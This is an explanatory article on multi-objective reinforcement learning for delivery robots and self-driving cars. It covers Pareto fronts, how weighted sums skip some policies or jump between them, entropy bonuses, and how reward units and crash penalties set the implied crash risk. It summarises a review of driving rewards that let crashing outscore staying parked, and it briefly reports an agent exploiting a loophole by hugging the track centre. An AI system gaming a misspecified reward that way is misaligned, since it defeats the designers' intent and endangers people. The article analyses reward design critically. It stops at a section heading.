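# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for trading speed against safety, and how weighted sums bias the result

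## Speed and safety as separate rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, with a separate score for each goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single score. The difference matters when goals conflict, as speed and safety usually do in robotics. A delivery robot that drives faster completes more deliveries but also hits more things. Most engineers handle the conflict by multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding the results, so the robot again learns from a single number. The weights then determine how many deliveries make up for a collision, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately.

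### Learning from one number

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the single-reward case as a loop between an agent (the learner) and its environment (everything the agent cannot change at will). At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later the environment produces a new state and a number, the reward. A delivery robot's state might include its position, battery charge and latest sensor readings, and its action could be as fine as setting a motor voltage or as coarse as choosing the next street. If the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, the loop is a Markov decision process. This process is defined by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule that assigns the rewards.

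A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy gives one at random, with set probabilities.

Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over one run. A plain sum works for tasks that end, such as a game or a working shift. If a task has no end, the sum could be infinite, so the return usually includes a discount that multiplies each later reward by one more factor of γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

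G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the eleventh reward is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. These goals conflict because searching finds more cans than waiting for people to bring them, but also drains the battery. By choosing −3, the designer makes one rescue cancel out the reward for three cans, and the agent learns only from the total. Sutton and Barto do not consider this much of a restriction. Their "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number.

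### Learning from several numbers

A multi-objective Markov decision process keeps the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It replaces the reward number with a vector, a list that has one number for each objective. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, stress that nothing else changes: the return is still a sum of rewards, only now a sum of vectors. A policy π therefore has a value vector, its expected return on each objective:

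V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Each r is a vector, and E is the average over random outcomes. Quantities to be minimized, such as collisions, have a minus sign, so a higher number is better on every objective.

Unlike two numbers, two vectors often cannot be ranked. One policy may be faster but less safe than another, and the decision process doesn't specify which difference should count for more. In the talk *It depends*, Felten puts this in programming terms by noting that argmax, which picks the largest item, is not defined on vectors.

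Some comparisons need no extra information. Policy π dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one i

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all such policies. One policy can rarely be best on all objectives, so *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), like most work in the field, defines optimality through dominance. This definition assumes only that users prefer more of any one objective, other things equal. Such users have no reason to choose a dominated policy, whatever their priorities. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a sensible scoring rule that would violate this assumption.

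### A delivery robot with three policies

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three deterministic policies. Each run lasts 1,000 hours and, for simplicity, each policy always produces the same results.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Collisions per run | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 12 | 10 | (12, −10) |
| B (middling) | 6 | 6 | (6, −6) |
| C (slow) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |

The first entry of each vector is the number of deliveries per hour, which equals the number of deliveries in the run divided by 1,000. The second is minus the number of collisions in the run. Adding up a reward vector of (0.001, 0) for every delivery and (0, −1) for every collision, without discounting, gives these totals.

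All three policies are Pareto optimal because, among them, more deliveries always come with more collisions. A makes 12 deliveries an hour with 10 collisions, B makes 6 with 6, and C makes 2 with none. B would dominate a fourth policy with 5 deliveries an hour and 7 collisions, value vector (5, −7), because B delivers more and collides less. Dominance cannot rank A, B and C, so choosing among them requires a judgement about how much a collision matters relative to a delivery.

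Whether a policy is Pareto optimal also depends on which other policies are available. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. If the agent must repeat one action forever, it has three policies, and all three are Pareto optimal. If it can alternate between the first two actions, it does better on both objectives than by repeating the third, provided the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Choosing between the first two with a fair coin toss also beats repeating the third, because it yields an average of 1.5 per step on each objective instead of 1.

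Choosing at random closes such gaps in general. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the known result that, for processes with finitely many states and actions, the value vectors of stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. So B stays on the robot's front only if the robot must stick to A, B or C. A designer may have reason to require this, as in the survey's example of clinical treatment, where flipping a coin to decide a patient's therapy may be inappropriate.

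### From a value vector to a score

Scalarisation is any rule that turns a vector of rewards or returns into one number. The most common rule is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. For n objectives it reads:

w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)

The weights are positive and by convention add up to 1. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the score. Sometimes the weights are already known. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine that produces several minerals, where the objectives are the kilos of each mineral and the weights are the day's market prices. The weighted sum is then what the output would sell for. There is no market price for a robot hitting a pedestrian's shin, so the designer has to make up a weight.

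With weights of 0.8 on deliveries and 0.2 on collisions, policy A scores highest, at 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 7.6, while B scores 3.6 and C scores 1.6. Swapping the weights changes the scores to −5.6 for A, −3.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so C scores highest.

If the weights are unknown at training time, or likely to change, the sensible thing to compute is a convex coverage set: a set of policies that contains a best policy for every possible weighted sum. Formally, a set K of available policies qualifies if, for every w, some policy π in K satisfies

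w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every available policy π′

In the delivery example, A and C form a convex coverage set because B, although it is on the Pareto front, is not the best policy under any weights. Researchers also use the term "convex hull" for the set of all policies that are best under at least one choice of weights. A convex coverage set can be smaller because, when two policies tie for best, it needs to keep only one.

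### Where the field came from

Work on decision processes with several objectives goes back at least to White and Kim in 1980 and White's paper of 1982. Three decades later, Roijers and colleagues surveyed the area and found a growing but fragmented literature in which authors seldom stated when a problem needs special methods. The reward hypothesis made that question pressing, because if every goal reduces to one number, a designer could convert any multi-objective problem into a single-objective one and would need no special methods.

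According to the survey by Roijers and colleagues, such a conversion requires the designer first to specify a scalarisation, and then to build an ordinary decision process in which the expected return of every policy in every state equals its scalarised value. They describe three situations in which one of these steps fails.

- A public transport system has to trade travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. The weights do not exist yet when planning happens, and replanning the whole system every morning may be infeasible.
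- A new train line would make the system faster but block a beautiful view. Here the people deciding may be unable to state a weight at all, especially if they are a committee. Choosing between actual alternatives is easier for them than pricing hypothetical ones.
- The designer knows the scoring rule exactly, but it is not a weighted sum. The scores of single steps may then no longer add up to the score of the run, and standard algorithms stop working.

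*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) gives practitioners a procedure for choosing an algorithm. It starts from the user's utility function, which gives the value the user places on each combination of results and need not be linear. The designer collects whatever is known about that function and decides whether stochastic policies are acceptable. These two steps determine whether to look for a single policy, a convex coverage set or a whole Pareto front, and the designer then picks an algorithm to find it.

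Computing power is less of an obstacle in robotics than it used to be. Janwani and Novoseller's *MO-Playground* (2026) runs both simulation and learning on graphics processors and approximates Pareto sets within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods that run on ordinary processors. In one demonstration, a simulated humanoid learns to walk under six objectives, including smoothness and efficiency.

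### Why designers add the rewards up anyway

The weighted sum has one mathematical property that explains most of its popularity. Weighting the totals at the end gives the same result as weighting each reward on arrival:

w · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ (w · r₁) + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + … ]

In the delivery example, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, each delivery adds 0.0008 to the reward and each collision subtracts 0.2. Over a run of policy A, the rewards sum to 9.6 − 2 = 7.6, the same score as before. So the designer can compute w · r at every time step and give the result to the learning algorithm without changing the rest of the problem.

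What the algorithm then faces is an ordinary Markov decision process, and every standard method applies. Most of those methods rest on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

The Bellman equation assumes that a return is a sum of rewards over time. Combining the speed and safety rewards in a weighted sum preserves this property, unlike many other scalarisations. An ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward also always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the search can be limited to policies of that type.

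Weighted sums are well established in self-driving research. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) found that studies commonly used a linear combination of factors as the reward, usually with collisions as the safety term and speed as the efficiency term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still found the weighted linear combination typical. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes a better safety term for driving rewards but keeps a weighted sum, and it calls giving progress enough weight and shaping it with other terms "both common and effective". *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, lists the way designers aggregate objectives among the weaknesses of existing driving rewards.

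Felten describes how engineers use a weighted sum in practice. The engineer sets the weights, adds up the weighted objectives, trains the agent for hours or days, and looks at the resulting behaviour. If the behaviour is unsatisfactory, the engineer changes the weights and starts again. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies that a few guesses at the weights produced. It is also hard to choose new weights, because doubling the weight on an objective does not double the result on that objective.

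Summing the rewards also discards information that would help explain an agent's decisions. In an example from the same guide, somebody asks why a robot smashed a vase instead of swerving. If the agent was trained on one number, the only explanation available is that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the estimate or decide that the extra risk was worth taking.

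Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly, as evidence that the routine can miss better policies. In the first study, researchers trained a controller on one scalar reward and got acceptable results. In the second, researchers tried several utility functions with different settings and found some policies better than those from the first. This is one comparison on one device, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in driving or delivery.

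## How a weighted sum picks a policy, and which policies it never picks

An engineer who tunes weights can miss good policies for a geometric reason. The delivery robot's three policies can be plotted on a graph, with deliveries per hour on the horizontal axis and safety, defined as minus the number of collisions, on the vertical axis. C is at (2, 0), B at (6, −6) and A at (12, −10). The weights can be drawn on the same graph as an arrow from the origin. With equal weights, the arrow points up and to the right at 45 degrees, and extra weight on deliveries tilts it towards the horizontal.

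The score w · V depends only on how far a policy lies in the direction of the arrow. Points with equal scores therefore lie on a straight line at right angles to it. Sliding this line the way the arrow points raises the score, so the last policy it touches has the highest score.

### Three policies and one ruler

Put weight w on deliveries and 1 − w on safety. The scores are:

A: 12w − 10(1 − w) = 22w − 10

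B: 6w − 6(1 − w) = 12w − 6

C: 2w

A and C tie at w = 0.5, where both score 1 and B scores 0. B does not win at any weight. It beats C only when w is above 0.6, where A scores higher than both, and it beats A only when w is below 0.4, where C scores higher than both.

| Weight on deliveries | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −3.40 | −2.40 | 0.60 | C |
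| 0.49 | 0.78 | −0.12 | 0.98 | C |
| 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.02 | A |
| 0.70 | 5.40 | 2.40 | 1.40 | A |

Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the robot's collisions from none to ten per run and its deliveries from 2 to 12 an hour. An engineer who finds C too slow and raises the weight from 0.30 in small steps sees no change until the weight is near 0.50, and then gets the most dangerous policy available.

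The score does not jump when this happens. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable weighted score is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, so its graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. In the delivery example, the best score rises with slope 2 until w = 0.5 and with slope 22 afterwards. It passes through 1 at the kink without a break, while the number of collisions jumps from zero to ten. Someone monitoring only the training score would have to look at its slope to notice that the robot's behaviour had changed.

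A weighted sum never picks B because going from C to B adds more collisions per extra delivery than going from B to A. The step from C to B gains 4 deliveries an hour for 6 extra collisions, or 1.5 collisions per delivery. The step from B to A gains another 6 deliveries for 4 more collisions, or about 0.67 per delivery. A weighted sum applies the same tradeoff between deliveries and collisions to both steps, so if the step to B is worthwhile, the step to A is too.

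On the graph paper, the straight line from C to A passes through (6, −4), and B lies below it. At 6 deliveries an hour, B would need fewer than four collisions to have the highest weighted sum at some weight. With three collisions, for example, it would have the highest sum for w between about 0.43 and 0.54. Researchers in optimisation call points like B "non-supported". Frommann (2026) notes in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* that the choice of scalarisation affects whether a designer can reach them.

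Skipping B is harmless if the robot's owner values every delivery and every collision at a constant rate, because that owner would never choose B. But suppose the city revokes the robot's permit after a seventh collision in one run. A is then useless to the owner, and B makes three times as many deliveries as C. B is now the best choice, but no setting of the weights will select it.

### What changes if the robot may randomise

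People often say that weighted sums miss the "concave" parts of a Pareto front. A standard reference, *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), gives a geometrical argument that the method reaches all parts of the front only when the front is convex. That paper minimises costs. If one maximises rewards instead, the shapes are reversed, and the front that weighted sums can fully reach is one that many people would call concave. Under either convention, weighted sums miss the points in a dent, such as B, where the front curves away from the ideal corner.

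The rule is correct for A, B and C, but not for reinforcement learning in general. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for more than a decade researchers believed that the value vectors of ordinary policies form irregular shapes. They cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues and the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues, among other works, for this belief. Lu and colleagues prove that if the agent may randomise, the set of value vectors is convex, with no dents, so every Pareto-optimal value vector maximises some weighted sum.

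Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, sharpen this result and compare it with the deterministic case. For stochastic policies, the policies that maximise a weighted sum with positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. For deterministic policies, any policy that maximises such a sum is still Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may maximise no weighted sum.

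A two-state problem that Lu and colleagues use for illustration shows both cases. In state s₀, the first action earns (1, 5) and the second (5, 1). In state s₁, the first action earns (10, 1) and the second (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, the next state is s₀ or s₁ with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. An agent that starts in s₀ collects the reward there once in full. All later steps together add half of the reward in s₀ and half of the reward in s₁, so its value vector is 1.5 times the s₀ reward plus 0.5 times the s₁ reward. These are the results for the four deterministic policies:

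| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Value vector | Wins when the weight on the first objective is |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| first | first | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| second | first | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| second | second | (10, 2.5) | never |

None of the four policies dominates another, so all of them are Pareto optimal among deterministic policies. Like B, the policy worth (10, 2.5) does not win at any weight. If the agent can randomise, it can take the first action with probability 5/12 in s₀ and always take the first action in s₁. This earns (10, 4.5), which equals the (10, 2.5) policy on the first objective and is better on the second.

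The convexity result does not mean that weighted sums can find a policy like B, because B is no longer on the front once the agent can randomise.

### Why the reachable values have no dents

The shortest proof uses occupancy measures. An occupancy measure records how much of its discounted time an agent spends in each state taking each action:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + … ]

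Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The proof has four steps.

1. A policy's value vector is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. It is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure.

2. The possible occupancy measures are the solutions of a set of linear conditions. No entry may be negative, and for each state s the time spent there must equal the time that flows in:

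 Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

 Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Any x that meets these conditions belongs to a real policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), where b runs over all actions. (In a state that the agent never visits, any action will do.)

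3. If two measures satisfy linear conditions, so does every average of them. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex, a result that Lu and colleagues take from work by Kallenberg in 1983. As there are finitely many conditions and the entries cannot exceed 1, the set is a polytope. A linear function turns a polytope into another polytope, so the value vectors form one as well.

4. Take a Pareto-optimal value vector. No reachable point is better than it on one objective and at least as good on the others, so the region of better points and the set of reachable points do not overlap. Both are convex, which means that a flat surface (on graph paper, the ruler) fits between them. The arrow at right angles to that surface gives the weights for which the chosen vector has the highest score.

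The third step fails for deterministic policies. The average of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures usually belongs to a policy that randomises in some state, so an agent that cannot randomise cannot achieve it. Such an agent can reach only a set of separate points.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) describes where those points lie. Every corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy, and for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring corners on the front differ by the action in a single state. In the two-state problem, for example, the policies with values (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) are neighbours and differ only in their action in s₀.

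For a robot, the leap at a critical weight can therefore come from one changed decision, such as whether to cut through a pedestrian street. A realistic problem has many more than two states and probably many more corners, so most of its leaps should be smaller than the one from C to A, though a single decision with large consequences can still produce a large leap.

The theorem covers expected returns, either from one start state or averaged over a distribution of start states. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can use any stochastic policy. A neural network of limited size can represent only some of these policies, so the set of values that a trained controller can reach may still be non-convex.

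### Why the weights still cannot select a mixture

If the delivery robot may choose between its policies at random, its Pareto front is the straight line from C to A. A fair coin toss between A and C averages (7, −5), the midpoint. An owner who wants this compromise could only get it with w = 0.5, where it scores 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 1. But A, C and every other mixture of the two also score 1, so an algorithm given w = 0.5 may return any point on the line. Raising w to 0.501 makes it return A.

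Lu and colleagues identify this as a main reason why algorithms that use weighted sums find so few of the policies they could find in theory. Almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the polytope. A random draw will practically never hit weights that lead to a flat face, and even those weights don't determine which point on the face the algorithm returns. A second obstacle is that standard algorithms favour deterministic policies, and the summed reward provides no incentive to randomise.

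Qiu and colleagues use a simpler example, with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, every mixture of the two scores 0.5. They show that Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, can single out any of these mixtures, given the right weights.

Learning makes the jumps worse because an agent has only estimates of its values, and a small error in an estimate can change which policy it picks, just as a small change in the weights can. Lu and colleagues observed this on their two-state problem with MOQ, an earlier algorithm that trains one network to handle all weights. The correct output jumps from corner to corner as the weights change, but the network's estimates fluctuated around the corners, and it had learned a smooth transition between two of them where there should be a jump.

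Their remedy is to bend the flat faces. At every step they add the same bonus to each objective:

r̃ = r + α f(π(s)) × (1, 1, …, 1)

Here π(s) is the set of probabilities with which the policy picks its actions in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. The function f must be strongly concave, meaning its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Lu and colleagues use entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus makes the front curve outwards throughout. Each set of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly, and every point on the new front has weights that select it.

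To see the effect on the delivery robot, treat the choice between A and C as one action at the start of a run. With the entropy bonus, the best probability of choosing A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((10 − 20w)/α))

With α = 1 and w = 0.45, the robot chooses A in 27% of runs and averages 4.7 deliveries an hour with 2.7 collisions. With w = 0.55, it chooses A in 73% of runs. The share of runs in which it chooses A now changes gradually with w instead of jumping, and the owner can get the even mixture by setting w to 0.5.

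But the bonus also reduces safety. At w = 0.3, C never hits anything and clearly has the highest original score, yet the robot still picks A in 1.8% of runs because the bonus rewards randomness. Cutting α to 0.1 practically eliminates these runs but brings back the sudden switch: between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55, the probability of A rises from under 0.01% to over 99.99%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in general terms, noting that a small α stays closer to the original problem while a large α makes learning more stable.

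They built the idea into an algorithm called CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning) and tested it on four simulated walking robots, with separate rewards for goals such as forward movement and low effort. They trained each method five times and used ten random sets of weights at each test. CAPQL earned higher weighted scores than the earlier algorithms and varied less between training runs. On the hopping leg, one of the four robots, they also varied α between 0.02 and 0.8. Larger values made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at 0.8. The best setting evidently depends on the robot, since they used 0.2 for the hopping leg and 0.005 for the humanoid.

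These results are good evidence that CAPQL learns more reliably, but weaker evidence that the curved front is the reason. An entropy bonus also makes an agent try a wider variety of actions during training, which could improve its scores by itself. All the weights tested were within 22.5 degrees of one central direction, so we can't infer much from the scores about how well CAPQL would work for a designer who cares almost entirely about safety.

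### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results

A front without dents or flat faces still doesn't make weights easy to use. Imagine a different delivery robot with a speed dial. The owner can set it to any number d of deliveries per hour from 0 to 10, and the robot then has d²/10 collisions per run. This front curves outwards everywhere, so weighted sums can reach every setting of the dial. The score is

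wd − (1 − w)d²/10

and it is highest at d = 5w/(1 − w), or at the maximum of 10 if that formula gives more. An engineer who tries nine evenly spaced weights gets these results:

| Weight on deliveries | Deliveries per hour | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

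Three of the nine training runs produce the same policy, and three others differ by less than two deliveries an hour. Only one policy falls between 2.5 and 10 collisions, the range where the owner most needs to see the alternatives.

Das and Dennis's geometric explanation of the dents also explains this. The ruler just touches the curve at the winning point, so the weights set the slope of the front there, not the point's position. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long distance, so a small change in the weights skips most of that stretch. At a sharp bend or at the end of the front, many different weights pick the same point. To get policies at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 deliveries an hour, the engineer would need weights of about 0.29, 0.44, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67, which nobody could work out without already knowing the shape of the front.

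Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who study the same problem in robot planning, write that uniformly spaced weights are often inefficient and provide no bound on the error. They instead compute a finite set of weights whose best solutions come close to the best solution for any other weights. This spreads the computing effort more sensibly, but it cannot find a policy like B, because B is not the best solution for any weights.

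### What a coin toss does to safety

The convexity results imply that mixtures of A and C replace B on the front. A fair coin toss between A and C averages (7, −5), one more delivery an hour than B and one fewer collision. Any mixture that chooses A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 dominates B. At 0.4, the robot matches B's 6 deliveries with 4 collisions instead of 6.

But no single run looks like that average. If the robot tosses the coin once at the start, half of its runs have ten collisions and the other half have 2 deliveries an hour. B has six collisions in every run. Whether the coin toss is safer depends on what the owner is trying to avoid. The coin gives a 50% chance of a run with no collisions and a 50% chance of a run with more than six, while both chances are zero with B. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*,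 criticise existing algorithms for ignoring preferences of this kind, which they consider particularly important in autonomous driving. They redefine Pareto optimality to compare whole distributions of returns, not only their averages.

Averages are a reasonable guide when one party bears the total and the number of runs is large. Suppose a company operates 100 of these robots and pays for every dented bumper. If each robot does one run, B causes 600 collisions. The coin toss causes 500 on average and exceeds 600 only if more than 60 of the 100 tosses land on the fast policy, which happens less than 2% of the time. The coin toss is therefore the better choice as long as the damage is minor and the company covers all of it.

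The argument weakens when harm falls on particular people or grows faster than the number of collisions. A street where a robot makes a fast run has ten collisions, and a quiet run in another district doesn't help its residents. The permit rule described earlier revokes the permit after the seventh collision, so choosing by coin toss would lose it in half of all runs. A rule that capped only the average at six collisions would instead favour randomising, because the robot could choose A with probability 0.6 and average 8 deliveries an hour, two more than B.

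The robot could also randomise more often. The stochastic policies in the convexity proof make a random choice at every visit to a state instead of choosing a whole policy at the start. If the robot can switch between fast and slow driving every hour without side effects, and fast driving causes one collision per 100 hours, tossing a coin each hour gives about 7 deliveries an hour and about five collisions in nearly every run. That solves the permit problem, because few runs would reach seven collisions. But a pedestrian who meets the robot during a fast hour is in as much danger as under policy A.

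Grand-Clément (2026) observes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners, and that deterministic policies are the easiest to implement. A robotics company would have the same difficulty with the people affected by an accident if it could only tell them that a coin toss had set the robot's speed. A company that rules out randomising for this reason must again choose among A, B and C, and it needs a method other than a weighted sum to find B.

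## How units, penalties and discounting set the real price of a crash

In the delivery example, the best policy switches from C to A at a weight of w = 0.5, but only because the designer counted collisions one at a time. If the designer counts them in tens, A is worth (12, −1), B (6, −0.6) and C (2, 0). A then scores 12w − (1 − w) = 13w − 1 and C scores 2w, so they tie at w = 1/11, or about 0.09. With equal weights, A and C used to tie, but now A, the reckless policy, wins by 5.5 to 1, even though the robot and the streets haven't changed.

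A weight therefore means little until the designer converts it into the price of a collision in deliveries. This price is the amount one collision subtracts from the score, divided by the amount one delivery adds. In the original units with equal weights, a collision subtracts 0.5 and a delivery adds 0.0005, so the price is 1,000 deliveries. Counting collisions in tens cuts the subtraction to 0.05 and the price to 100 deliveries. A makes 10,000 more deliveries per run than C and has ten more collisions, so A scores higher than C whenever the price is below 1,000 deliveries.

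*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same reversal in a trained agent. The agent chose among three actions, each with two rewards weighted 0.1 and 0.9, and learned to pick the action with the best second reward. When the researchers multiplied every first reward by 20 and left the weights alone, the agent switched to the action with the best first reward. The multiplication had raised the first reward's effective weight from 0.1 to 2, more than twice the weight on the second. This mistake is easy to make with real robots because their rewards mix units. A vacuuming robot, for example, might earn points per square foot cleaned and lose points per kilowatt-hour used.

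### How much crash risk a penalty allows

Suppose a robot's fast mode saves 20 seconds on a trip, each second saved earns one point, and fast mode adds a 0.001 chance of a crash. Fast mode then gains 20 points and loses, on average, 0.001 times the crash penalty. The robot will use it unless the penalty exceeds 20/0.001 = 20,000 points.

The calculation also works in reverse. For a given penalty, the indifference point is the crash probability at which the risky choice and the safe one score the same:

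indifference point = points gained by taking the risk / crash penalty

A penalty of 1,000 points looks severe next to one point a second, but it puts the indifference point at 20/1,000, or 2%. A robot that maximises this reward will use fast mode at any crash risk below that. Fifty fast trips save less than 17 minutes altogether, so the designer has in effect priced a crash at 17 minutes. (If a crash also cancels the 20 points, the indifference point is 1.96%.)

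### What published driving rewards allow

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this arithmetic for reward functions from self-driving research. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing facts. For each reward function, they estimated the undiscounted return when the car reaches its destination, when it drives well until it crashes halfway, and when it stays parked.

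These estimates were possible for nine of the ten papers. Under seven of the nine reward functions, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 501 points, while a parked car earns none. The damage term subtracts at most 0.00002 points, the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

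The other two reward functions score a parked car higher than a crash, so they have indifference points. One comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and the other from a paper on crossing intersections.

| | LeTS-Drive | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Return for reaching the destination | −31.4 | 0.8 |
| Return for staying parked | −120 | −1 |
| Return for crashing halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
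| Crash risk at the indifference point | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Kilometres per collision at that risk | 1.02 | 0.11 |

The intersection reward shows where such a high risk comes from. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 in a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second time limit costs 1 point, and crashing halfway costs 10.1. Crossing at crash risk q scores the same as waiting when

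0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1

which gives q = 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. An agent that crashes on one attempt in seven would do better, by this reward, than one that never sets off. (For LeTS-Drive, the article's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to the published 1.02 km.)

Even LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine reward functions, scores driving higher than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The human figure is rough, since Knox and colleagues got it by multiplying sober teenagers' crash rate by 37, and they had to assume some route lengths. But no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.

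The comparison with a parked car leaves out the 500 or so points that an agent also forfeits by crashing halfway along the CARLA route. That loss gives an agent that can finish the route a strong reason not to crash. The comparison is more relevant to an agent that can't drive safely, for instance in a snowstorm. Human drivers sometimes stay at home in such conditions, but under seven of these rewards the agent would lose points by doing so.

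The indifference point is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for behaviour instead of outcomes (unsafe reward shaping)? | 13 of 19 papers use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
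| Does it rank two drives differently from people? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does it allow too much crash risk? | Yes in all 9, by the drunk-teenager standard |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | No blatant case, but one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Does it omit an outcome that matters? | No count; a reward that ignores passengers, for example, permits violent acceleration |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs, for example, both cover damage to the car |
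| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem, such as the discount factor? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping adds points for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Each added term changes how much a crash counts relative to other outcomes in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, lowers the reward for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some methods guarantee that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of them discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

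### Late crashes, early crashes and rare crashes

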